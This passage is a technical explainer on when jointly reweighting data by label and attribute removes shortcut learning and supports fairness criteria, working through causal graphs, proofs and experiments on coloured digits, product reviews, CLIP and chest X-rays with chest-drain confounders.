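where P'(A | Y) can be anything. For example, 90% of the cows in the training photographs might stand on grass, but only 10% of those the model meets later. Cows must be as common as before, and a cow on grass must look the same as before. The family does not cover a new type of camera or a fall in the number of cows.

The original distribution P and the balanced distribution Q both belong to this family. Q is the member with P'(A | Y) = P(A). A model is risk-invariant if its expected loss, or risk, is the same on every member.

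### The main result and its proof

Schrouff and colleagues' Proposition 4.2 has two conditions, both about the balanced data:

1. X_core ⟂ A | Y in Q.
2. E_Q[Y | X] = E_Q[Y | X_core], meaning that X_core carries everything the input can reveal about the label in Q.

If both hold, the ideal predictor on Q is risk-invariant and, in a sense that needs some care, optimal.

The proof of invariance is short. By condition 2, the ideal predictor f uses only X_core. Let r(y, a) be its average loss on examples with label y and attribute a. This number is the same throughout the family, because correlation shifts leave P(X | Y, A) alone. The risk on any member is therefore

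Risk on P' = Σ_y P(y) Σ_a P'(a | y) r(y, a).

By condition 1, examples with label y have the same distribution of X_core in every group, so r(y, a) is a single number r(y) for all groups. The probabilities P'(a | y) sum to 1, which leaves

Risk on P' = Σ_y P(y) r(y).

P'(a | y) no longer appears in the risk, so the risk is the same however the label and attribute are related. The argument holds for any loss, including the plain error rate. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing models, applies similar reasoning when the attribute is the source of the data.

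### What "optimal" means here

A model that exploits the attribute can do better on the original data. In the earlier hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples, 95% of group 0 but only 10% of group 1 have the label Y=0. Suppose the core features point to the correct label 80% of the time in every cell, and the background always reveals the group. The ideal predictor on the original data uses only the group, because the core features are less reliable. On the balanced data, it uses the core features instead.

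| Association in use | Accuracy, ideal predictor on original data | Accuracy, ideal predictor on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original data | 92.5% | 80% |
| None | 50% | 80% |
| Reversed | 7.5% | 80% |

So the balanced predictor does not have the lowest risk on every member of the family. Schrouff and colleagues conclude in their proof that it does, reasoning that it has the lowest risk on Q and the same risk on every other member. This does not follow, because other models can have lower risk on members other than Q, as in the first row of the table.

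Two weaker claims are true. First, the balanced predictor is the best of the risk-invariant models. Any other risk-invariant model has the same risk everywhere as on Q, and on Q it cannot have lower risk than the ideal predictor. Makar and colleagues define "optimal" this way, and *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) sets the same goal for tasks such as inferring occupations from biographies without relying on gender.

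Second, no model has a lower worst-case risk over the family than the balanced predictor. Any model's highest risk over the family is at least its risk on Q, which is at least the balanced predictor's risk on Q. The balanced predictor has that same risk throughout the family. Veitch and colleagues prove a similar result for models whose output would not change if only the attribute were different.

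Balancing therefore protects against a change in the association between group and label, but lowers accuracy if the association stays as it was. In the example, that loss is 12.5 percentage points, and balancing improves accuracy only if the group comes to predict the label less than 80% of the time.

### Checking the conditions on the original graph

Proposition 4.2 is about Q, but a developer draws the graph for the original data. Corollary 4.3 gives conditions on P that guarantee the same result:

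1. X_core ⟂ A | Y in P.
2. {X_attr, X_mix} ⟂ {Y, X_core} | A in P.

The first condition is the same as before, because weighting does not change the distribution of inputs within a cell. The second requires the rest of the input to be unrelated to the label and the core features once the group is known.

To see why these are enough, write X_rest for X_attr and X_mix together. The definition of Q and the two independences give

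Q(x_core, x_rest, y) = Σ_a P(x_rest | a) P(x_core | y) P(y) P(a) = P(x_core | y) P(y) P(x_rest).

The factor P(x_rest) is the same for every label, so it cancels when we compute the probability of a label given the input:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x_core).

The ideal predictor on the balanced data is thus the one a developer would get by training a model on only the core features of the original data. Joint balancing achieves this without anyone separating those features from the rest.

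Now consider an anti-causal task with a purely spurious link, meaning that label and attribute are associated only through non-causal paths. If there is no X_mix, the graph is

X_core ← Y ← U → A → X_attr.

The first condition holds because, as in the earlier anti-causal graph, Y blocks the only path between X_core and A.

The second condition concerns paths from X_attr to Y or X_core. These paths all begin with X_attr ← A ← U, where A is the middle of a chain. Conditioning on A blocks them, so this condition holds too.

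Deciding whether a real task has this graph requires subject knowledge. Makar and D'Amour (2022) argue in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* that detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays plausibly has this graph when the attribute is the patient's sex, because pneumonia causes the abnormal findings and looks much the same in men and women. Their counterexample is detecting heart conditions from electrocardiograms when the attribute is age. The same heart condition looks very different in a child and an adult, so the recording contains entangled features and the second condition for joint balancing fails.

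Most causal tasks fail the first condition, because Y is a collider when a common cause links it to A. But a causal task can pass if the link comes from selection into the dataset. Suppose good writing makes reviews helpful, mentions of famous brands have no effect, and the two are unrelated across all reviews. A website then publishes every helpful review that mentions a famous brand but only half of the other helpful ones. With S for publication, the graph is

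X_core → Y → S ← A → X_attr.

Looking only at published reviews opens the path through S, so helpfulness and brand mentions become associated. But Y is still the middle of a chain between X_core and S, so conditioning on Y separates X_core from A. Veitch and colleagues also find that a purely spurious link due to selection implies the same independence as an anti-causal task. Makar and colleagues' suggestion that their results extend to any graph with a purely spurious link is too broad, because it overlooks causal tasks with a common cause.

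The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still work when they are not met. Suppose the fur colour of bears depends on both species and landscape, which violates the second condition, but body shape identifies the species with certainty. Fur colour then adds no information about the species, and the ideal predictor on the balanced data is always right, whatever the landscape. The ideal predictor on the original data is also always right, so balancing can matter only because real training falls short of the ideal.

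### A test with coloured noise

Schrouff and colleagues tested the anti-causal case on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was below 5 (Y=0) or not (Y=1), and about 2% of the labels were deliberately wrong. They covered the top of each image with coloured noise, red for A=0 and blue for A=1. In the original training data, 95% of the images with Y=0 had red noise, compared with 10% of those with Y=1. (The paper's main text prints these figures as the probabilities of the two labels given red noise, which is impossible because they add up to 105%. The appendix has them the right way round.)

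The team trained some small neural networks on 30,000 of these images and others on a jointly balanced set of the same size. They then tested all of them on 2,000 images in which colour and label were unrelated.

| Measure on the test images | Trained on original data | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.717 | 0.880 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.380 | 0.836 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.539 | 0.018 |
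| Accuracy of guessing the colour from the model's internal representation | 0.996 | 0.486 |

The equalized-odds gap is the difference in the model's average output between the two colours, calculated for each label and then averaged over the labels. The appendix defines the worst group by colour alone, but the figures only make sense if the groups are combinations of colour and label. With two colours of equal size, an average accuracy of 0.717 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.380 would put the other group's accuracy above 1.

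The first model scored 0.937 on images with the original association between colour and label, and 22 points lower on images without it. The balanced model scored 0.871 on data like its own training set and 0.880 on the test images. These similar scores are weak evidence of risk-invariance, because colour and label are unrelated in both sets.

Worst-group accuracy is more informative. Accuracy after any correlation shift is a weighted average of the accuracies in the four cells, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, which is about 0.84 for the balanced model and 0.38 for the other. The balanced model's worst-group accuracy did, however, vary by about 0.075 between runs. Adding a training penalty for outputs that depended on colour given the label made little further difference, which suggests that balancing had already achieved most of what such a penalty could.

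Schrouff and colleagues added the noise themselves, so they knew the graph was correct. The experiment therefore supports the theory, but we cannot use it to estimate how often real data meet the conditions.

### Tests on birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues had already tested the same weights on more realistic images. With limited data, the few examples that carry large weights make training erratic, so the researchers also penalized differences in the model's internal representation between groups in the weighted data.

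One test used pictures of gulls and warblers pasted onto water and land, with 90% of the birds on the matching background. The weighted model performed best among those without this kind of penalty when the association between bird and background changed. Adding the penalty improved its performance further.

The other test used chest X-rays from CheXpert. Makar and colleagues left out many of the healthy women, so that 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They measured AUC on test data with the same association between sex and pneumonia and on test data without it.

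| Training method | AUC, same association | AUC, no association |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Joint weights | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Joint weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

A model that used only X_core would have the same AUC in both columns, because its outputs for sick and for healthy patients would have the same distributions in both. The weighted model's AUC fell by 0.17, so it was probably still using sex. Weighting may therefore not make a trained network risk-invariant, even if the graph is right. The comparison with the unweighted model is less reliable, because that model's training seems to have been unstable. In theory it should do best on data like its own training set, but it scored only 0.71 there, with a standard error of 0.063 over five runs.

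### What the conditions imply for fairness

The first condition also determines which fairness criteria hold. If X_core ⟂ A | Y in the original data, then in the balanced data

Q(x_core, y, a) = P(x_core | y) P(y) P(a).

The attribute is therefore jointly independent of the label and the core features, so any model that uses only the core features satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity on Q. Schrouff and colleagues prove the three cases separately, for X_core itself. For a model trained on the whole input, the second condition must also hold, since otherwise the model may use more than the core features.

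Only equalized odds is guaranteed to survive when the model goes back to the original population. In the hypothetical dataset, the predictor that follows the core features gives these results:

| | Balanced data, each group | Original data, A=0 | Original data, A=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share predicted positive | 48.5% | 23% | 74% |
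| Positive predictions that are correct | 78% | 17% | 97% |

The last two rows differ between the groups because only 5% of group 0 are truly positive, compared with 90% of group 1.

Makar and D'Amour prove that, under the anti-causal graph, the best risk-invariant model satisfies equalized odds on every member of the family. If the model's average output differs between the two labels, it violates demographic parity on every member except the balanced one. They also show that any model satisfying equalized odds on the training data is risk-invariant, because its average loss for each label is the same in both groups. Enforcing equalized odds usually lowers accuracy somewhat on the training distribution, but a model can satisfy it and still perform as well as any risk-invariant model.

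Their experiment, again with pneumonia and sex in CheXpert, fits this pattern. They tested each model on six sets of X-rays, in which the association between pneumonia and sex ranged from strongly reversed to slightly stronger than in training. An ordinary network did best when the association matched the training data and got worse quickly as it weakened. Models that violated equalized odds less had a steadier loss across the six sets.

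Demographic parity was not associated with a steadier loss. A penalty pushed one model towards demographic parity on the unweighted data, where most of the women had pneumonia and most of the men did not. To make average predictions similar for both sexes, the model learned to counter this correlation by lowering a patient's score if she was a woman.

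## Causal structures in which joint balancing fails

Joint balancing makes the label and the attribute independent of each other, but it does not control how either relates to the input, so it can fail even when every weight is correct. Schrouff and colleagues tested three graphs that violate the conditions for success: a causal task with a common cause, an anti-causal task with a second attribute, and an anti-causal task with entangled features.

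### A causal task with a common cause

In the earlier example of product reviews, good writing makes a review helpful, while a product's popularity affects both its "helpful" votes and whether its reviews mention a famous brand:

X_core → Y ← U → A → X_attr.

Because Y is a collider, this graph violates the first condition for joint balancing, X_core ⟂ A | Y.

To see what balancing does here, write the distribution of the core features in group a as an average over labels:

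P(x_core | a) = Σ_y P(x_core | y, a) P(y | a).

The left side is the same in every group, because X_core and A are independent in the data as a whole. Both factors on the right differ between groups, but their differences cancel. Joint balancing replaces P(y | a) with P(y) and leaves the other factor alone:

Q(x_core | a) = Σ_y P(x_core | y, a) P(y).

The differences no longer cancel, so balancing creates an association between X_core and A that the original data did not have.

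Suppose a single core feature, c, is 1 for well-written reviews and 0 for the rest, and A is 1 for reviews that mention a famous brand. Half of all reviews are well written, half mention a brand, and the two are unrelated. To keep the arithmetic short, let brand mentions track popularity perfectly, so that A can stand in for U. The probability that a review is helpful is then:

| | No brand (A=0) | Famous brand (A=1) |
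|---|---|---|
| Poorly written (c=0) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Well written (c=1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In group 0, 30% of the reviews are helpful, compared with 70% in group 1. In group 0, 83.3% of the helpful reviews and 35.7% of the unhelpful ones are well written. Balancing gives these two sets equal weight, so the share of well-written reviews in group 0 rises from 50% to 59.5%. In group 1, 64.3% of the helpful reviews and 16.7% of the unhelpful ones are well written, so the share falls from 50% to 40.5%. In the balanced data, reviews that mention a famous brand appear to be worse written, although brand and writing are unrelated.

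Schrouff and colleagues simulated a similar graph. After resampling the data, they found no sign of dependence between the label and the attribute (p = 0.34) but clear dependence between the core feature and the attribute (p < 0.0001).

Balancing still does some good in the example. If the text reveals both the quality of the writing and the brand, the ideal predictor changes as follows:

| Review | Original data | Balanced data |
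|---|---|---|
| Poorly written, no brand | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Poorly written, famous brand | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Well written, no brand | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Well written, famous brand | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Balancing removes most but not all of the reliance on the brand. A famous brand now raises the prediction by about 9 percentage points instead of 40, whereas a predictor that used only the writing would output 0.3 and 0.7 regardless of brand.

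Whether the balanced predictor is risk-invariant depends on what changes between training and use. With a cut-off of 50%, it labels a review helpful exactly when the writing is good. If brand mentions stop tracking popularity and nothing else changes, it is right 70% of the time, as on the original data. But a correlation shift, by definition, keeps P(X | Y, A) fixed, and under that kind of change its accuracy goes from 70% on the original data to 74% on the balanced data and 78% if the association between label and brand reverses. The two kinds of change coincide in an anti-causal task, where weakening the link between U and A does not change P(X | Y, A), but they differ in a causal task. Schrouff and colleagues classify balancing in this graph as risk-invariant but not optimal, which fits the first kind of change better than the second.

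Their experiment used Amazon clothing reviews, with helpfulness votes as the label. They added an artificial attribute by attaching the suffix "xxxx" or "yyyy" to common words such as "the" and "my". A random variable influenced the choice of suffix and flipped some of the labels, which linked the two. They then trained BERT, a language model, on a class-balanced and a jointly balanced version of the data. The last three rows of the table below come from test reviews in which suffix and label were unrelated.

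| Measure | Class balancing | Joint balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's own training distribution | 0.658 | 0.574 |
| Accuracy without the association | 0.558 | 0.583 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.092 | 0.399 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.542 | 0.060 |

Schrouff and colleagues interpret the fall from 0.658 to 0.574 as a large loss in performance, but the fall by itself does not show that balancing made the model lose useful information about the reviews. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the class-balanced model could use the suffixes on its own training distribution. On data without the association, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate.

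The jointly balanced model also did worse than random guessing in its worst cell. The suffixes are probably not the main reason, since the model's average output for a given label hardly depended on them. It may instead have predicted one label too often. An overall accuracy of 58% on a two-way choice suggests that helpfulness was hard to predict from the text.

### A second attribute linked to the label

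Joint weights use only the attribute that the developer chose to balance. In wildlife photographs, for example, the time of day might also be associated with the species, because some animals are active only at night. Call this second attribute V, and let X_V be the features it produces, such as darkness. The graph includes

Y → X_core, A → X_attr and V → X_V,

with unrecorded common causes linking Y, A and V to one another. Balancing species against landscape leaves darkness as a clue to the species. This violates the second condition, because part of the remaining input is related to the label even among photographs of the same landscape.

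Schrouff and colleagues tested this by adding a green cross to their coloured digits. The cross appeared on one side in 80% of the images with Y=0 and on the other side in 90% of those with Y=1. They balanced label against colour, ignored the cross, and tested the model on images in which neither colour nor cross was related to the label. Accuracy fell from 0.769 on the training distribution to 0.647 on the test images, where worst-group accuracy was 0.555. Without the cross, the balanced model had scored 0.880 and 0.836 on the same two measures.

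The cross may not explain the whole drop, because the network also seems to have trained poorly. The cross's position alone identifies the correct label in 85% of the training images, so a model that ignored the digit could have scored higher than the 0.769 this one achieved.

A natural response is to balance the second attribute too, and then a third. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried this on a large scale. They studied how CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions, associates occupations with men and women. They argued that balancing gender against occupation may not be enough, because a model might still link pilots with men if cockpits resemble machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

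To block such routes, they asked a language model for objects that might connect gender with an occupation. It suggested 42, including briefcases, helmets and microscopes. The usual joint weights are useless with so many variables, because 42 yes-or-no variables define more than four trillion combinations, nearly all of them empty. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead looked for weights w that satisfy a condition on each pair of variables:

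E[w · (A_k − π_k) · Y_r] ≈ 0.

Here A_k is one gender category, π_k is its target share, and Y_r is one occupation or object. A similar condition, without Y_r, brings each category to its target share. For two yes-or-no variables, zero covariance is the same as independence, so this removes each pairwise association. But gender can still be associated with combinations, such as a helmet and a briefcase in the same picture.

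Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, each on a billion image-caption pairs. Balancing gender and occupation reduced two kinds of bias: a general tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for pictures with no relevant evidence, and differences in how strongly the model linked occupations to each gender. Balancing the 42 objects as well reduced the general tendency further in some models, but made the occupation bias worse than balancing without them. The researchers think this was probably because no set of weights could satisfy all the conditions at once, so the conditions for objects conflicted with those for occupation.

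In their causal analysis, an object associated with both gender and the core features leaves a path open between gender and those features, even when gender and occupation are independent. Balancing every such object would close the path, but balancing only some of them can strengthen the dependence between gender and the core features. A developer who adds variables to the weights one by one therefore has no guarantee that each step helps.

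Balancing with the objects still worked better than no balancing in a test on SigLIP, a related model trained on better-filtered data. The researchers showed the model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the occupation with the largest gap between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, that gap fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of more varied photographs. Accuracy on standard tests of image classification and retrieval rose slightly.

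### Entangled features

Entangled features cause a different problem, because a model can respond to the attribute through them even if the developer has recorded and balanced every relevant variable. In this graph, label and attribute both affect X_mix:

Y → X_core, Y → X_mix ← A, and Y ← U → A.

Joint balancing removes the association that came from U. But the model predicts from an input that includes X_mix, which is a collider. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that Y and A can be independent in the balanced data and still be dependent given X. The second condition for joint balancing fails because X_mix depends on the label even within a group.

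Schrouff and colleagues built a simple case from the coloured digits. In the training images, the noise was blue if Y or A was 1 and red if both were 0. In the test images, the noise colour depended only on A.

| Label | Attribute | Colour in training | Colour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y=0 | A=0 | Red | Red |
| Y=0 | A=1 | Blue | Blue |
| Y=1 | A=0 | Blue | Red |
| Y=1 | A=1 | Blue | Blue |

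All four combinations of A and Y were equally common in training, so A alone gave no information about Y. But among blue images, A=0 implied Y=1. Colour alone was also informative, because every red training image had Y=0.

If colour were the only input, the ideal prediction on the balanced data would be 0 for a red image and 2/3 for a blue one. The average prediction would be 1/3 in group 0 and 2/3 in group 1, which violates demographic parity even though half of each group has a positive label.

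The trained model also had the digits as input. Its accuracy was 0.903 on the training distribution and 0.672 on the test images, with a worst-group accuracy of 0.000. These figures are consistent with a model that predicts Y=0 for every red image and classifies blue images by their digit. If it classified digits correctly 87% of the time, about as often as the balanced model in the version without entanglement, it would score 0.90 in training and 0.69 on the test. It would get every red image with Y=1 wrong, since that combination never appeared in training.

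The zero accuracy overstates the effect of a correlation shift alone. The test changed how colour depends on the label and the attribute, whereas a correlation shift keeps P(X | Y, A) fixed. If red images still always had the label Y=0, the same rule would score between 87% and 94% however strongly Y and A were associated. The rule would still not be risk-invariant, because images with Y=0 are easier to classify in group 0, but no cell would have an accuracy of zero. The experiment is more relevant to developers who expect the entangled features to change, for example when a model trained on bears in one region has to recognise bears whose fur varies differently with the landscape.

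Puli and colleagues give a numerical example in which a correlation shift is enough to cause trouble. The input has two entangled features:

X₁ = Y − A + noise and X₂ = Y + A + noise.

Here Y and A are continuous, and A equals aY plus noise, where a sets the strength and direction of their association. The covariance between X₂ and Y is proportional to 1 + a, so X₂ rises with the label when a = 0 but falls with it when a = −2. (The paper attributes this reversal to X₁, but it follows from the formulas for X₂.) A predictor trained on balanced data, where a is effectively zero, can therefore rely on a relationship that later reverses. Puli and colleagues show that such a predictor can then do worse than one that ignores the input.

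Adding the two features solves the problem in this example, because it cancels the attribute and leaves 2Y plus noise. The sum is a representation r(X) that satisfies Y ⟂ A | r(X) in the balanced data, so once the sum is known, the attribute doesn't help predict Y. Puli and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor based on such a representation does at least as well as one that ignores the input on every distribution in the family.

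For images, nobody can write down the right combination, so their method, NuRD, has to learn it. NuRD first balances the data by weighting it or generating new examples. It then trains a representation to predict the label, penalizing any information that the label and representation together give about the attribute. The weighted version improved pneumonia detection on a deliberately difficult dataset. In training, 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones came from another, and the test set reversed this. Ordinary training reached 37% accuracy on the test set, well below chance, and NuRD reached 61%.

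The researchers used the border of each image as the attribute, which shows signs of the scanner but not of pneumonia, so they did not need to record the scanner itself. Their main comparisons are with ordinary training and so do not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from the weights.

The benefit of separating features also depends on how strong the association is. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several separation methods, with and without rebalancing, on data in which the association was reversed. On artificially altered digits, none did substantially better than ordinary training when up to 85% of the training examples with the attribute had a positive label. At 95%, most raised the AUC by about 5 to 10 percentage points. The results on chest X-rays from CheXpert were less regular.

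### Balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

Schrouff and colleagues show in Proposition 5.1 that the balanced distribution need not have the independences implied by the graph with the unwanted path between label and attribute removed. Developers who balance their data often assume that the weights erase this path and leave the rest of the graph intact, which can therefore be wrong.

The causal task provides a counterexample. If we delete the arrow from U to A, the graph becomes

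X_core → Y ← U and A → X_attr.

No path connects X_core to A, so the graph implies they are independent. In the balanced reviews, however, 59.5% of group 0 and 40.5% of group 1 were well written.

Joint balancing can fail because deleting an arrow changes how new data would arise, whereas weighting only changes how often existing kinds of example appear. Weights cannot alter P(X | Y, A), the distribution of inputs for each combination of label and attribute. In an anti-causal task, the label and attribute produce the input, so deleting the link through U would also leave this distribution unchanged, and weighting gives the same result as deletion. In a causal task, the label comes from the core features and U, so deleting the link between U and A would change the distribution in a way that weights cannot reproduce.

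Balancing can also disrupt a relationship that the developer wanted to keep. Another of the counterexamples is the chain

A → X → Y,

in which the attribute affects the label only through the input. For instance, a student's region might affect their exam results through the quality of its schools, while a university admits students on the basis of those results alone. Given the results, region says nothing more about admission.

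Suppose the two regions have the same number of applicants, and the university admits 30% from one and 70% from the other. Joint balancing multiplies the odds of admission by 2.33 in the first region and by 0.43 in the second. If an applicant from each region had the same results and a 50% chance of admission, their chances in the balanced data would be 70% and 30%. Admission therefore depends on region among applicants with identical results, which was not true before balancing.

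Joint balancing fails for a different reason when features are entangled. The task is anti-causal in this case, so balancing has the same effect as deleting the link through U. But the remaining graph still contains Y → X_mix ← A, where Y and A both cause X_mix.

### Penalties before and after balancing

Proposition 5.1 matters most to developers who combine balancing with another method. One common choice is to add a penalty during training that pushes the model's output towards independence from the attribute. Veitch and colleagues worked out which kind of independence suits each graph. They wanted the output f(X) to stay the same if only the attribute were different, and derived what such a model must satisfy on the original data:

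- In an anti-causal task, f(X) ⟂ A | Y, which is equalized odds.
- In a causal task where the link comes from a common cause, f(X) ⟂ A, which is demographic parity.
- In a causal task where the link is purely spurious and comes only from selection, f(X) ⟂ A | Y again.

A model can satisfy these conditions and still respond to the attribute in individual cases, so a penalty based on them doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the attribute. The usual penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. For demographic parity, the penalty compares the model's outputs between groups, and for equalized odds it does so separately for each label.

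A penalty that does not match the causal graph can do harm. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict from an Amazon review whether the product was tagged as clothing, which is an anti-causal task. The attribute was the reviewer's sentiment. To test the model, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, then measured how much its predictions changed. The equalized-odds penalty made the model less sensitive to these swaps. The demographic-parity penalty, which does not match this graph, made it more sensitive than no penalty.

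In the causal task, a penalty that suits the original data can become the wrong one after balancing. In the worked example, a model that used only the quality of the writing would output 0.7 for good reviews and 0.3 for poor ones. On the original data, its average output is 0.5 in both groups, so a demographic-parity penalty does not penalize it. On the balanced data, the averages are 0.54 for reviews without a famous brand and 0.46 for those with one. The penalty now pushes the model to give less weight to the writing, or to use the brand to offset the difference. Either change moves the model away from the predictor the developer wanted.

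Schrouff and colleagues found this effect in the Amazon reviews with artificial suffixes. They tested models on datasets with different associations between suffix and label. With a medium or strong penalty on the original data, accuracy was nearly the same across these datasets. On the jointly balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more. At the same penalty strength, models trained on balanced data were also less accurate overall. This comparison is better evidence of harm from balancing than the earlier one with class balancing, because here the penalty discourages both models from using the suffixes.

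Veitch and colleagues guarantee that a model trained with the penalty on the original data will perform well in new populations only if the effects of the core features and the common cause on the label simply add up. The worked example meets this condition because good writing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a helpful vote whatever the brand. If good writing helped only popular products, the relation between writing and votes would depend on the mix of products, so a model could not learn the relation for a new population from data on the old one.

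**Entangled features.** Balancing fails here on its own but works when combined with the equalized-odds penalty. The task is anti-causal, so X_core ⟂ A | Y holds both before and after balancing. The penalty is therefore sound on the balanced data, and in theory it would also work without balancing. In the coloured digits, it discourages the model from using colour, because images with Y=0 are red in one group and blue in the other. When Schrouff and colleagues added the penalty at medium strength to the balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose markedly, and overall accuracy on the test images came close to accuracy on the training distribution. Very strong penalties disrupted training.

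When the green cross was present as a second attribute, the same penalty gave worse results than balancing alone. Accuracy on the training distribution levelled off, accuracy on the test images was low, and worst-group accuracy fell to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the model relied entirely on the cross. The colour penalty does little to prevent this, because the position of the cross reveals little about the colour once the label is known.

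Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose choosing a separate penalty for each attribute. They prove that no single independence condition is right for every kind of relation between attribute and label. To use their method, CACM, a developer needs to know only whether each attribute is independent of the label, an effect of it, or linked to it by a common cause or by selection, and does not have to draw the full graph.

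One experiment tested CACM on digits whose colour was associated with the label and whose rotation was not. Both attributes behaved differently in the test data. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| What changed in the test data | Ordinary training | CACM |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 30.9% | 70.4% |
| Rotation | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Both | 25.2% | 54.1% |

When both attributes changed, CACM more than doubled the accuracy of ordinary training but still did little better than guessing. It also cannot correct for an unrecorded attribute unless the recorded ones capture its influence.

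**Demographic parity after balancing.** The choice of penalty also affects which fairness criteria hold on the balanced data. If an equalized-odds penalty fully succeeds, all three criteria hold on that data, for the reason given earlier. Schrouff and colleagues prove that a demographic-parity penalty guarantees neither equalized odds nor predictive parity. Their counterexample uses three fair coins. The core feature records whether the first and second coins match, the label whether the first and third match, and the attribute whether the second and third match. Any two of these variables are independent, so the data pass both checks, but any two together determine the third. Among examples with Y=1, the core feature is 1 for everyone in one group and 0 for everyone in the other.

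The appropriate remedy for a failure of joint balancing therefore depends on the graph:

| Graph | Effect of joint balancing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, purely spurious link, no entangled features | Removes the ideal predictor's reliance on A | None needed |
| Causal, with a common cause | Reduces reliance on A but makes X_core depend on A | Demographic-parity penalty on the original data, without balancing |
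| Anti-causal, with a second attribute V | Leaves V as a clue to the label | Balance V as well, or choose a penalty for each attribute |
| Anti-causal, with entangled features | Leaves the model able to use A through X_mix | Equalized-odds penalty, with or without balancing, or a representation like that of Puli and colleagues |

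## Balancing on the wrong attribute

Developers usually balance the attribute on which they saw a gap, so if a model makes more mistakes on women, they balance by sex. But the model may be relying on something else that is more common in one sex, in which case balancing by sex doesn't remove the cause. Researchers tried several explanations for one such gap, in models that read chest X-rays, before they found a likely cause.

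### A gap between men and women in chest X-rays

*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) investigates why, in earlier studies, some models diagnosed one sex better than the other even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Some researchers suspected that breast tissue obscured women's lungs. Weng and colleagues drew training sets of a fixed size from each of two public collections, NIH ChestX-ray8 (112,120 images) and CheXpert (190,299 frontal images). Women made up 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients in each training set, and the team repeated this for ten random splits of the data. The test sets always had equal numbers of men and women. Some patients had more than a hundred images, so the team kept only one per patient, choosing one labelled with the disease where possible.

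The sex ratio of the training data did not by itself explain the gap for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. On the NIH images, models did better on men at every ratio, even after training only on women. On CheXpert the pattern was reversed. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, made the models slightly worse for both sexes but did not close the gap. When Weng and colleagues trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, a large gap appeared only on NIH test images. They concluded that the main cause was some unknown property of the datasets.

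In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for that property by examining where the models failed. They clustered images with similar internal representations, separately for patients with and without the disease, and compared the clusters with the best and worst predictions. For pneumothorax, the comparison pointed to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to release the trapped air. Models gave higher scores to images with a drain whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Their predictions were worst for patients who had a pneumothorax or a drain but not both.

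Drains were not equally common in men and women:

| Images with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These rates could explain why the gap reversed between the collections. Among NIH patients with a pneumothorax, more men than women have a drain, as a percentage of each sex, which makes the men's disease easier to detect. In CheXpert, drains are more common in men than in women among patients without a pneumothorax, which causes false alarms. A model that scored CheXpert images only by whether they showed a drain would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. We can't calculate this for NIH because its drain labels covered only patients with a pneumothorax.

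To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues compared AUC for men and women on two versions of the CheXpert test data. The difference was statistically significant when drains appeared at their natural rates (p < 0.001), but not when they were equally common in men and women (p > 0.1). Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so the test could have missed a modest gap. The result is good evidence that drains produced most of the measured gap, but because the team balanced only the test images, it doesn't show how a model trained on drain-balanced data would perform.

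The evidence is weaker for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where heart monitor wires were the suspected cause of the sex gap. Olesen and colleagues checked 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. Models were evidently treating wires as a sign of the disease. But the team did not count wires separately for men and women, so the link between wires and the sex gap is still a hypothesis.

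Newer models also respond to drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that all but one of the models tested detected pneumothorax better on images with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's internal representations. On NIH images, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and there was no notable gap between men and women. This result fits the explanation, since a model that relies less on drains should also have a smaller sex gap, but it comes from only one model.

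A causal graph shows why changing the sex ratio could not help. Let G be the group in which the gap appears, here sex, and A the artefact, here a drain. Doctors insert drains to treat pneumothorax, at rates that differ by sex, so the graph is

X_core ← Y → A → X_attr, with G → A.
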